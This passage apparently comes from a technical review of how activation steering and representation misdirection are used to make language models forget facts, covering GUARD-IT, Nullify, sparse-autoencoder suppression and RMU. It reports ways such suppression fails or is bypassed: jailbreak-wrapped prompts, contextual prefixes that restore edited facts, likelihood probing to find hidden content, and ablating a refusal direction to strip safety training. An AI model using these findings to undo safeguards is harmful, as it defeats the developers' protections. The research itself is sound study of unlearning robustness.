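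Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimated that, in many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure because it depends on limiting each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

Another part of the compensation comes from later neurons that normally subtract some of what an earlier component adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. McGrath and colleagues saw late feed-forward layers behave this way, and at layer 23 this accounted for almost all of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to small groups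 of neurons, which differed between prompts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights are the main explanation for self-repair. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed only in one fact. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict, and varied the signal in these neurons with a number $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they don't distinguish the two statements, and at −1 they have the values from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict was approximately

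$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, it contributes −2 normally and 1 when $\lambda$ is 0. It responds to the signal in the same way before and after the ablation, although the change in its contribution can make it seem to start compensating only afterward.

Of 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The difference is probably because swapping the value of one or two neurons changes the stream's length less than replacing a head's whole output.

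Both kinds of compensation can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually almost stopped doing so.

A recovered logit is therefore weak evidence that the model stores a fact twice. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that information took several routes through the network. When they replaced the main neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, the models' preference for the right verdict kept 43% to 47% of its original strength, so other parts of the network must have carried information about which statement was true.

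Models can also recover as they write a longer text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B away from the topic of a question. In 3.8% of cases, the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that seemed to be involved, and setting them to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

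### Edited facts that resurface

A model can still give its old answer after its weights are edited. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the original answer when extra text comes first. In one example, they edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump as the US president instead of Joe Biden. The edited model answered "Donald Trump" to a plain prompt, but it answered "Joe Biden" when the prompt began by asking whether Joe Biden was the president.

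Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods with three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the answer repeated several times, or a question containing the answer. With the Wikipedia prefix, models edited with PMET and AlphaEdit, two methods that nearly always passed the usual tests, returned to the original answer in 70% and 73% of cases. The test was built from facts that had already resurfaced after edits with ROME or two other methods, so these are not typical failure rates.

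Applying the logit lens to each component's output at the last token showed that feed-forward blocks tended to make the original answer less likely, while certain attention heads in later layers strongly favoured it. Zeroing these heads lowered the original answer's probability by 16 to 25 percentage points across three models and two editing methods, and raised the new answer's probability by 3 to 14 points.

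They then split each head's output matrix into simpler parts using singular value decomposition:

$$W_O = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i r_i^\top$$

The head can write only combinations of the vectors $u_i$, and the input determines how much of each it writes. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, removing the 10% of these vectors that most favoured the original answer lowered that answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

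Xie and colleagues concluded that these heads and vectors encode the original knowledge. But all three prefixes contain the original answer, so the heads may have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it from the weights. In the early layers, the new answer ranked above the original in the stream at the subject's last token, which is consistent with copying. The experiment shows how the old answer reaches the output, but not that the heads store it.

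A smaller experiment on unlearning partly avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget a series of targets by raising its error on text about them. They then searched automatically for suffixes that made the model answer questions it had begun to refuse, and found 50 working prompts about 26 targets. Some later attention heads again contributed to the original answer. Removing the top 5% of their output vectors lowered its probability from 54% to 35%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29%.

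The suffixes did not have to contain the answer, so this is better evidence that the knowledge survived in the model. But the search for suffixes used the right answer as its target, so a suffix might have supplied part of it. The result also gives little indication of how often unlearned knowledge can return, because it includes only prompts on which the attack worked.

### Steering between recall and copying

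A model may fail to give a stored answer because the prompt offers a different one. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) used steering to switch between the two answers. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, so they wrote one sentence stating that records place it in the Americas, and another that mentioned the Americas but had nothing to do with the ridge. From 7,642 such examples covering 27 kinds of fact, they computed a vector $v$ by taking the mean activation at the tokens of the false answer in the irrelevant sentences and subtracting the mean in the relevant ones. Adding $v$ should make the model ignore the context and recall the fact, and subtracting it should make the model copy the false answer.

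The test questions were ones that the models could answer correctly without misleading context. When the context authoritatively stated a false answer, the models almost never gave the right one. Adding $30v$ at an early layer raised the share of right answers on one set of questions to 66% in Gemma 2 2B, about 74% in T5Gemma 2B, and 25% in OLMo 2 1B. Steering did not change the weights, so the misleading context had been keeping stored answers out of the output. A test that used only the misleading prompts would have wrongly suggested that the models did not know these facts.

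After steering at the false answer's tokens in Gemma, later layers attended less to those tokens and more to the subject. The right answer then became more likely than the false one. This change in access fits how models usually recall facts, with attention moving information from the subject to the last token.

Steering also worked in the other direction. When the false answer appeared in a vague sentence, the models usually did not use it, but subtracting $3v$ made Gemma copy it in up to 34% of cases. Farahani and colleagues describe copying as easier to induce than recall because a smaller edit was enough, the edit worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token, and it hardly affected fluency. Inducing recall required a much stronger edit and made the text less fluent, although Gemma's best success rate was higher for recall than for copying. All three models were small and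 were instructed to copy an answer from the context if they found one.

The edit restored recall only when it acted on the false answer's tokens. Steering at the subject or the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the right answer, which the models had already shown they could recall. If steering fails to recover a fact, the edit may have been in the wrong place.

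## Can steering make a model forget without changing its weights?

A steered model keeps all its original weights, so steering alone cannot delete a fact. At most, it can make the model respond to certain questions as if it had never learned the answers. Applying a single vector to every prompt does this badly, and the more successful methods differ mainly in how they decide which prompts to steer.

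### One vector for every prompt

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested steering on two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral. They trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones and used its weights as a direction, which they added or ablated while the model ran. Adding the direction raised scores on TruthfulQA and ablating it lowered them. But as they increased the strength, accuracy on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, either stayed the same or fell together. A joint fall suggests that the model got worse at answering questions in general rather than forgetting hazardous knowledge specifically.

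Steering along a truthfulness direction can selectively reduce accuracy on hazardous questions, even though truthfulness has no special connection to hazardous knowledge. Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr's weights to shift activations along such a direction on hazardous text but not on ordinary text. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 54.9%. The run-time version's problem was therefore probably that it had no way to treat prompts differently, rather than its choice of direction.

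A direction computed from hazardous text would not solve this by itself. Suppose the stream's projection onto a "hacking" direction is 8 for a question about malware, 5 for a harmless question about networks, and 0 for a question about history. Subtracting 8 units changes these projections to 0, −3 and −8, so the history question's projection shifts as much as the malware question's. Ablation sets all three to zero, which doesn't affect the history question but still changes the projection for the harmless networks question.

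A single vector also becomes less specific when the forget set covers many unrelated people. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) argue that as the set grows, its mean activation approaches the mean of all the data. Suppose each person's activations differ from the overall mean by a vector of length 10, and these vectors are mutually perpendicular. The average of $n$ of these vectors has length $10/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2 for 25 people and 1 for 100. Making the average longer doesn't restore the lost detail, because its cosine similarity with any one person's vector is still $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for 100 people. The problem is smaller if the forget set covers a single topic, since the average keeps whatever the texts have in common.

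### Steering only the prompts that match

GUARD-IT, the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), keeps several vectors and uses them only on prompts that resemble the forget set. The first two steps happen once, before anyone uses the model:

1. A small text encoder, separate from the language model, turns each document in the forget set into a vector. A clustering algorithm then groups similar documents. On TOFU's 5% split, which covers ten authors, it chose ten clusters.
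2. The language model reads the documents, and a program averages its activations at one layer to get a vector for each cluster. It also computes $r$, the mean activation for the retain set.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the language model runs as usual. Otherwise, the program averages the vectors of all matching clusters to get $p$.
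4. The program removes the part of $p$ that lies along $r$:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

5. It rescales $v$ to the typical length of an activation, giving $\hat v$. It then subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of this vector and restores the stream's original length:

$$h' = \|h\|\, \frac{h - \alpha \hat v}{\|h - \alpha \hat v\|}$$

For example, let $r = (2, 0)$ and $p = (3, 1)$, so that $v = (0, 1)$. If activations typically have length 5, then $\hat v = (0, 5)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, subtracting $\alpha \hat v$ changes a stream of $(4, 3)$ to $(4, 2)$. Restoring its length to 5 gives about $(4.47, 2.24)$. The second entry is lower than it was originally, but the rescaling has raised the first entry, which the subtraction left unchanged.

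Restoring the length keeps later layers from receiving unusually long or short vectors. Like plain subtraction, the edit removes no information at the layer where it happens, as long as the subtracted vector is shorter than $h$. Someone who knows $\alpha\hat v$ can recover $h$ from the edited vector $h'$. The original must equal $\alpha\hat v + t h'$ for some positive number $t$, and only one such $t$ gives a vector with the same length as $h'$. In the example, $t = 0.894$ gives back $(4, 3)$.

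GUARD-IT worked best when applied about a quarter of the way through the models, earlier than the middle layers that engineers usually choose for steering behaviour. Turani and colleagues suggest that models encode associations with particular people or things earlier than abstract behaviours, and that an early edit leaves more layers to turn the changed residual stream into coherent text.

### How well GUARD-IT forgets

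Turani and colleagues tested GUARD-IT on TOFU with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using the 1% and 5% splits. They measured forgetting with a memorization score, which combines four measures of how well a model reproduces the answers it should forget and, despite its name, rises as the model forgets. Steering raised the score from at most 0.09 to at least 0.53 in all six combinations of model and split, while utility on other questions stayed within 0.01 of the unsteered model's. The steered models' text was somewhat less fluent.

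The results for the smallest model include two comparisons that show what each part of the method does:

| 1B model | Utility, 1% split | Memorization score, 1% split | Utility, 5% split | Memorization score, 5% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| One vector, no gate | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
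| Gate with an instruction to refuse | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Without the gate and the clusters, a single vector steered every prompt, and the model's utility fell to zero. The memorization score alone would have made this look like successful forgetting. The 3B model's utility fell less, from 0.67 to 0.52 on the 1% split.

The gate doesn't use the language model's activations. It worked equally well when Turani and colleagues replaced the text encoder with keyword matching, so it acts mainly as a topic filter. Any prompt the filter misses goes to the unmodified model. On the 5% split, the gate caught 86% of the questions about forgotten authors and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated prompts. When the researchers wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's restrictions, it caught 74%.

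To test whether the gate would be enough without steering, it was set to add an instruction to refuse instead. The memorization score on the 1% split was then only 0.13, compared with 0.68 for GUARD-IT. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which the instruction left mostly unchanged. The comparison may be unfair to refusal, however. Overlap with the correct answers was still 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. If this describes the model's actual replies, the small model often ignored the instruction.

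The 1B model's forget quality on the 1% split was 0.77, far above TOFU's threshold of 0.05, so the test could not distinguish the steered model from the retrained reference model. On the 5% split, it was 0.0014. Much of this difference comes from the number of questions. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The two p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.15 with 40 questions and 0.19 with 200. With 200 questions, a gap of 0.15 would also fail, with a p-value of about 0.02. The steered model was therefore only slightly closer to the reference on the 1% split, where the test had too little data to detect the difference.

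Steering can also suppress more than deletion would. On the news part of MUSE, a model retrained without the articles still scored 33.1 on questions about their content, while GUARD-IT scored 0.7. Steering also made the forgotten TOFU answers less likely than comparable text the model had never seen. An attacker who knows this can look for unusually unlikely text to find what the developer tried to hide.

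GUARD-IT also succeeded on WMDP with Zephyr, one of the models on which Dang and colleagues' run-time steering had failed. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. But MMLU averages over dozens of subjects, so losing harmless knowledge about computer security would barely lower the score.

Turani and colleagues state that "the forgotten content stays in the parameters", and that anyone who has the weights or can remove the stored vectors can recover the original model. They recommend the method for models that users can access only through a company's servers. Even there, suppression can be incomplete. When asked how his parents' jobs had influenced an author it was supposed to forget, the steered 8B model correctly identified his father as a florist and his mother as a game developer.

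### Building the selection into a matrix

Nullify, from Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), has no separate gate. Instead, it multiplies the activation by a matrix that should give almost zero for prompts the model should still answer. Let $h_*$ be the stream at the last token of the user's prompt. At each of ten layers, the program adds the same correction at every position of the prompt:

$$h_t' = h_t + \alpha M h_*, \qquad M = \Delta P$$

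The matrix $P$ keeps only directions along which retained prompts have little or no activation. If retained prompts always produce streams like $(4, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 3, 0)$, then $P$ keeps the third entry and sets the first two to zero. The correction is then zero for these prompts, whatever $\Delta$ is. For a forgotten question with the stream $(3, 2, 0.5)$, $P$ produces $(0, 0, 0.5)$, which $\Delta$ can turn into the desired steering vector.

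That vector is another difference in means. Zhai and colleagues run the model on each forgotten question twice, followed once by its memorized answer and once by a phrase such as "I don't know", and subtract the second mean activation from the first. They choose $\Delta$ by least squares so that forgotten questions produce approximately this vector. A negative $\alpha$ then steers the model away from the memorized answers.

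Real activations rarely leave many directions unused, so Zhai and colleagues keep the 75% of directions in which retained prompts have the least activation. The correction for those prompts is therefore small but not zero. The method also doesn't guarantee a small correction for a new harmless prompt. In the example, any prompt whose third entry was 0.5 would receive the full correction, whatever its topic.

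On Llama 2 7B, Nullify reached a forget quality of 0.96 on TOFU's 5% split and 0.58 on the 10% split. Utility was 0.62 on both, the same as for the original and retrained models. Without $P$, utility was only 0.36, even with a much weaker correction. Replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length lowered forget quality on the 5% split to 0.47, still well above the usual threshold, so disturbing the right prompts in an arbitrary direction was enough to pass the test.

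A high forget quality also did not mean that the model stopped giving the answers. Zhai and colleagues counted how often a reply contained a phrase from the correct answer:

| Type of prompt | Original model | Retrained model | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97.5% | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| Paraphrased question | 47.8% | 12.8% | 21.8% |
| Text to force the start of the reply | 63.3% | 8.7% | 22.2% |
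| Several worked examples first | 38.8% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Fill in the blank or multiple choice | 28.5% | 21.0% | 3.0% |

Nullify leaked the answer to a plain question about three times as often as the retrained model, but much less often for some other kinds of prompt. These differences cancel out when leakage is averaged over six kinds of attack, so the two models' identical averages of 9.5% are misleading.

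On MUSE's news articles, Nullify lowered the score for forgotten knowledge from 0.63 to 0.27, near the retrained model's 0.33. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.54 to 0.51. Zhai and colleagues say the method suppresses access to memorized answers only while it is active. They did not test attackers who could inspect it or turn it off.

### Steering models that also read images

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, found that for models that take both text and images, a direction computed from text alone worked much less well than one that also used images. They built their direction from the model's refusal behaviour instead of the forgotten facts, using two sets of inputs. The first paired ordinary images with harmful requests that the model refused. The second paired jailbreak prompts with images they had altered slightly to make the model comply. The direction is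 the mean activation on the first set minus the mean on the second, so it points towards refusal.

Like Nullify, the method uses a matrix that gives nearly zero for retained prompts and produces the steering vector for forgotten ones. Ding and colleagues tested it on questions about fictitious people, using Qwen 2.5 VL 7B. These are its accuracies on classification questions:

| Steering | Forgotten people | Forgotten people, reworded questions and altered images | Retained people | Real celebrities |
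|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 68.8% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| Text-only direction, selected prompts | 48.4% | 65.6% | 65.7% | 78.1% |
| Text-and-image direction, every prompt | 15.2% | 7.2% | 13.29% | 4.05% |
| Text-and-image direction, selected prompts | 19.2% | 38.4% | 65.86% | 78.32% |

Steering only selected prompts preserved almost all the other knowledge, but made forgetting less reliable when the questions and images changed. The model answered 38.4% of the altered questions correctly, against 19.2% of the original ones. The direction could suppress these answers, since accuracy fell to 7.2% when the researchers applied it to every prompt. The matrix probably failed to detect some questions about the same people. The direction also steers the model towards refusal, so low accuracy may mean that the model declined to answer, not that it could no longer identify the person.

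### Turning down features from a sparse autoencoder

Another approach is to split the activation into smaller parts and suppress only those related to the forgotten topic. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$h \approx b + \sum_q z_q\, d_q$$

Each direction $d_q$ is a feature, and $z_q$ is how active it is. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing $h$ and having many active features, so most $z_q$ are zero for any given token. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because many features seem to correspond to a recognisable concept. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder for a small Gemma 2 model. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features, including one for terms related to cyber threats.

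If $S$ is the set of features to suppress, a program can subtract what they contribute:

$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{q \in S} z_q\, d_q$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the features' estimated contributions. Clamping instead sets each chosen feature to a fixed value $c$ whenever it is active, which adds $(c - z_q)\, d_q$ to the stream. If a feature's activity is 3, clamping it to −2 subtracts $5d_q$. Both edits leave the stream unchanged when none of the chosen features are active, so the features also act as a gate.

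How selective this gate is depends on how selective the features are. Wang and colleagues report that steering with features removes knowledge of a topic but also makes the model worse at other tasks, because different tasks can share features. When they tested six of the model's 26 layers, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell most at layer 3 and progressively less in deeper layers. The suppression was also vulnerable to jailbreaks. Under four kinds of jailbreak prompt, accuracy on the hazardous questions was 13.59% lower with their own method, which uses the features to guide changes to the weights, than with run-time feature steering.

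Narrow targets are harder still, and Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, trace part of the difficulty to how sparse autoencoders learn. Under simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction error is

$$L = \sum_j E_j (1 - C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is how much concept $j$ contributes to the variation in activations, and $C_j$ is the share of this that the autoencoder captures. Training therefore favours concepts that account for a lot of variation. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on TOFU, the three main directions of background activity had about 329 times as much energy as the three main directions left in the forget-set activations after removing the background. At that ratio, capturing 1% more of the background reduces the error more than capturing everything specific to the forgotten authors. The autoencoder may then blend facts about one author into features for biographies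 in general.

Zehavi and colleagues tried to correct this by changing how the autoencoder is trained. They wrote several versions of each text about an author the model was meant to forget, then trained the autoencoder to give those versions similar features that differed from the features of text to be retained. They then subtracted the features that were much more active for that author than for the background. On TOFU, this worked substantially better than a standard sparse autoencoder in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and was competitive with methods that change the weights. They do not claim that it deletes the facts from the model's parameters.

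## How is steering trained into the weights to make a model forget?

Run-time steering has no effect if someone runs the model without it. A developer who wants to release a model's weights can instead fine-tune the model to shift its own activations whenever it processes forget-set text. This is called representation misdirection, and its variants differ mainly in where they shift the activations.

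### RMU sends forgotten text to a random vector

The best-known variant is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the WMDP questions. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activation at a chosen layer when the model being trained reads a text $x$, and let $h_0(x)$ be the activation of a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \, \| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \, \| h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \|^2$$

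Here $u$ is a random unit vector, $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term pulls the activations for all forget-set text towards the same vector, $c\,u$. The second keeps the activations for retain-set text where they were.

Training changes only a small part of the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* found it sufficient to compute the loss at one layer and update that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to unlearn on a model with 34 billion parameters. In experiments on Zephyr 7B, Dang and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 and updated only the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks in layers 5, 6 and 7, which hold about 2% of the model's weights.

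The retain set in *The WMDP Benchmark* is general Wikipedia text. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but unlearning worked better without them, because training on closely related material could reteach the model the forgotten knowledge. The loss therefore does not directly protect harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous topics.

An early version of the paper used a different target. Researchers ran the model on "You are a novice at" followed by a hazardous topic, then on the same sentence with "an expert", and subtracted the second activation from the first. Training then moved forget-set activations by a multiple of this difference. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Of three earlier unlearning methods, the one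 that lowered biology accuracy the most still left it at 45.2%, with MMLU at 53.7%. RMU later replaced the novice-minus-expert vector with a random one and works about as well, so the target does not need to represent ignorance of the topic.

### Why the random vector must stay fixed

The program draws $u$ once, before training starts. Dang and colleagues tested drawing a new vector at every step instead, using a variant of RMU whose target is $h_0(x) + c\,u$. Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with a fixed vector, but only to 53.1% with a new vector at each step. The activations' average cosine similarity with the original ones was 0.11 with the fixed vector and 0.98 with the changing one.

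They explain that updates towards inconsistent targets undo each other. This also follows from the squared loss, which is lowest at the average of the targets. If the vectors come evenly from all directions, their average is zero, so the average target is

$$\mathbb{E}_u \left[ h_0(x) + c\,u \right] = h_0(x)$$

and the best solution is not to move the activation at all.

RMU usually draws each entry of $u$ between 0 and 1, then scales the vector to unit length. These vectors all point partly in the same direction, so their average is about 87% as long as a single one. Resampling them would probably still push activations in a consistent direction, so the argument for a fixed vector is strongest when entries can be negative.

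### Why misdirection stops the model from answering

A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describes RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the model processes hazardous text. The later layers work as before, but their input is no longer useful.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates this with the TOFU author whose parents were a florist and a game developer. If all forget-set tokens end up with the same activation vector, later layers receive the same input for both parents and must treat them alike. The model might give both the same occupation, or no answer. The paper also proves that when RMU's forget loss is small, so is the loss of PINT, the paper's own method, which trains the activations to be statistically independent of the next token.

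Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what this does to the logits. They assume that training succeeds, so that each forget-set token has the activation $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error with variance $\eta$ in each entry. Let $g$ be the function computed by the remaining layers, $J$ its matrix of derivatives at $c\,u$, and $W$ the unembedding. The logits are then approximately

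$$W g(c\,u + \epsilon) \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \epsilon$$

The first term is the same for every prompt, and the second is random, with covariance $\eta\, W J J^\top W^\top$. The logits therefore contain almost nothing about the question, and Huu-Tien and colleagues expected the model to be less confident in the tokens it generates.

To test this, they gave Zephyr 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit for each of the first 30 tokens of every reply. After RMU, these logits were lower and less spread out than in the original model. The result fits the prediction but doesn't fully establish it, because the highest logit can fall without its token becoming less probable.

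The same approximation explains why RMU resists some automated jailbreaks. These attacks use gradients to choose which prompt tokens to change. If the activation is always close to $c\,u$, changing a token hardly affects the output, so the gradients are nearly zero.

Both arguments assume that each token's activation reaches the target. But Huu-Tien and colleagues define the activation in the loss as an average over all tokens in a text, as do Dang and colleagues. If one token's activation is $c\,u + e$ and another's is $c\,u - e$, the average is $c\,u$ and the forget loss is zero, although later layers can still distinguish the two tokens.

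### When activations are longer than the target

A larger $c$ lowers WMDP accuracy further, but it also lowers MMLU accuracy more. The right value depends on the layer, because activations get longer with depth. Huu-Tien and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and tried every layer of Zephyr from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10, where forget-set activations started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. From layer 11 on, they started out longer than 6.5 and stayed the same length, the forget loss did not converge, and the model did not forget.

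One possible reason is that a single large contribution can lengthen a residual-stream vector, whereas shortening it requires cancelling much of what earlier layers have added. Huu-Tien and colleagues did not test this, but they found that later layers respond less to a disturbance of a given size, which is another reason to use a larger target there.

Their solution, adaptive RMU, sets the target's length from the original activation:

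$$\text{target} = \beta \, \| h_0(x) \| \, u$$

With $\beta = 5$, the target is always five times as long as the activation, so an activation of length 4 gets a target of length 20, and the engineer no longer has to search for a separate $c$ at each layer. Compared with RMU, this method lowered average accuracy on the biology questions by a further 13.1% at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. For cybersecurity, the further reductions were 3.6% and 9.6%.

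The gain was smaller at layer 7, where RMU already worked. Accuracy fell from 28.8% to 23.7% on biology and from 28.8% to 26.5% on cybersecurity, but MMLU also fell, from 56.8% to 55.0%. Since guessing gives 25%, most of the remaining difference in WMDP scores is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

### Addition and ablation as training objectives

RMU discards the original activation and puts a new vector in its place. Dang and colleagues instead trained models to carry out the two edits familiar from run-time steering. Their methods keep RMU's retain term and change only the target for forget-set text. For a unit vector $v$, the targets are

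$$\text{representational addition (RAd):} \quad h_0(x) + c\,v$$

$$\text{representational ablation (RAb):} \quad h_0(x) - c\,(h_0(x) \cdot v)\,v$$

RAb with $c = 1$ is ordinary directional ablation. But Dang and colleagues used $c = 50$ to ablate truthfulness in Zephyr, which makes the target projection −49 times the original. Despite its name, the objective at this setting reverses and enlarges the component along $v$ instead of removing it.

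They compared their truthfulness direction with a random one:

| Zephyr 7B | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Random vector added | 25.6% | 55.9% |
| Truthfulness direction added | 28.2% | 54.9% |
| Random direction ablated | 50.2% | 57.7% |
| Truthfulness direction ablated | 32.9% | 52.0% |

Adding a random vector made the model forget, but ablating a random direction had little effect. Dang and colleagues point out that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction, so ablating it removes nothing meaningful. This can't be the whole explanation, because truthfulness has no special connection to hazardous knowledge either.

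A simpler explanation is that the two edits move activations by very different distances. Addition moves every activation by $c$, whatever the direction. Ablation moves it by $c\,|h_0(x) \cdot v|$, which is small if $h_0(x)$ has a small component along $v$. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between an activation and a random direction is typically about 1/64, so random ablation with $c = 50$ would move an activation by about 0.8 times its own length. In the test with a fixed random vector, the cosine between old and new activations was 0.11, which implies a shift of about nine times the original activation's length, assuming the shift was perpendicular to that activation.

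The paper's other experiments, which used different ablation multipliers for different concepts, support this. If the random controls used the same multipliers as the concepts they were compared with, WMDP accuracy after random ablation was 52.1% at $c = 40$, 50.2% at 50, about 44% at 90 and 37.7% at 120. MMLU accuracy also fell, to 53.8% at 120. Random ablation does make the model forget if the multiplier is large enough.

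The choice of direction still affects how much other knowledge the model loses. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, with a multiplier of 450, ablating the truthfulness direction lowered the score for knowledge the model should forget from 46.4 to 3.2 and the score for knowledge it should keep from 67.7 to 60.6. Ablating a random direction lowered them to 2.6 and 2.1, so the model lost nearly everything the test measured.

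RAd's and RAb's targets also keep more information than RMU's. Suppose two forget-set texts have activations $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and $v = (0, 1)$. With $c = 10$ and $u = v$, RMU sends both to $(0, 10)$, so a later layer can't distinguish them. RAd sends them to $(3, 11)$ and $(1, 12)$, which differ as much as before. RAb with $c = 50$ sends them to $(3, -49)$ and $(1, -98)$, and dividing the second entry by −49 restores the originals. Even a model that reached RAd's or RAb's targets perfectly would keep all the information in these activations. It would fail on the questions because later layers cannot use activations so far from their usual range.

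### Side effects on truthfulness, sentiment and refusal

When the target contains a concept direction, training also changes behaviour related to that concept. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, Zephyr scored 39.0% before unlearning, 44.9% after RAd with the truthfulness direction, and 26.1% after RAb with the same direction. Using random vectors instead changed the score by less than one point.

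Dang and colleagues tested sentiment by asking the model to label film reviews as positive or negative. The original Zephyr labelled 82.5% of negative reviews correctly. After RAd with a direction from negative to positive, the model labelled 43.9% of them correctly and 44.9% as positive. With a random vector, it labelled 77.1% correctly. RAd with the opposite direction, from positive to negative, lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.6% to 69.4%.

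However, random vectors used as controls were sometimes harmful. In one Mistral model, adding a random vector left MMLU at 51.3%, but the model gave neither label for 93.2% of positive reviews.

The largest effects were on refusal. Adding a refusal direction made Llama 3 8B refuse all harmless test requests, up from 3.8%. Ablating that direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. Someone could therefore remove a model's safety training while appearing only to remove hazardous knowledge, a kind of misuse that Dang and colleagues warn about.

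Film reviews and everyday requests are unrelated to bioweapons or hacking, so these results suggest that training shifted activations that it should have left unchanged. The retain term only penalises shifts on the retain set, which here was Wikipedia text. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports a related problem, in which one forget-set token in an otherwise harmless question can make the model misbehave. The paper compares such tokens to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and proposes adding random noise to make the model less sensitive to them.

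Some of the damage to general ability may come from changing directions that many topics share. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared RMU on Llama 3.1 8B with a version that removes the dominant components from the gradient before each update. Accuracy on the forget questions was similar, at 28.7% and 28.0%, but MMLU accuracy was 52.8% with plain RMU and 64.1% with the modified version.

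### LUNAR redirects the model towards "I don't know"

A model trained with a random target often writes nonsense about forgotten topics. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses as its target the region of activation space that the model already uses when it declines a question, so that the model says coherently that it can't answer.

They first collect reference prompts that the model declines. These can be harmful requests, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a meaningless name. The redirection vector is the difference between two mean activations:

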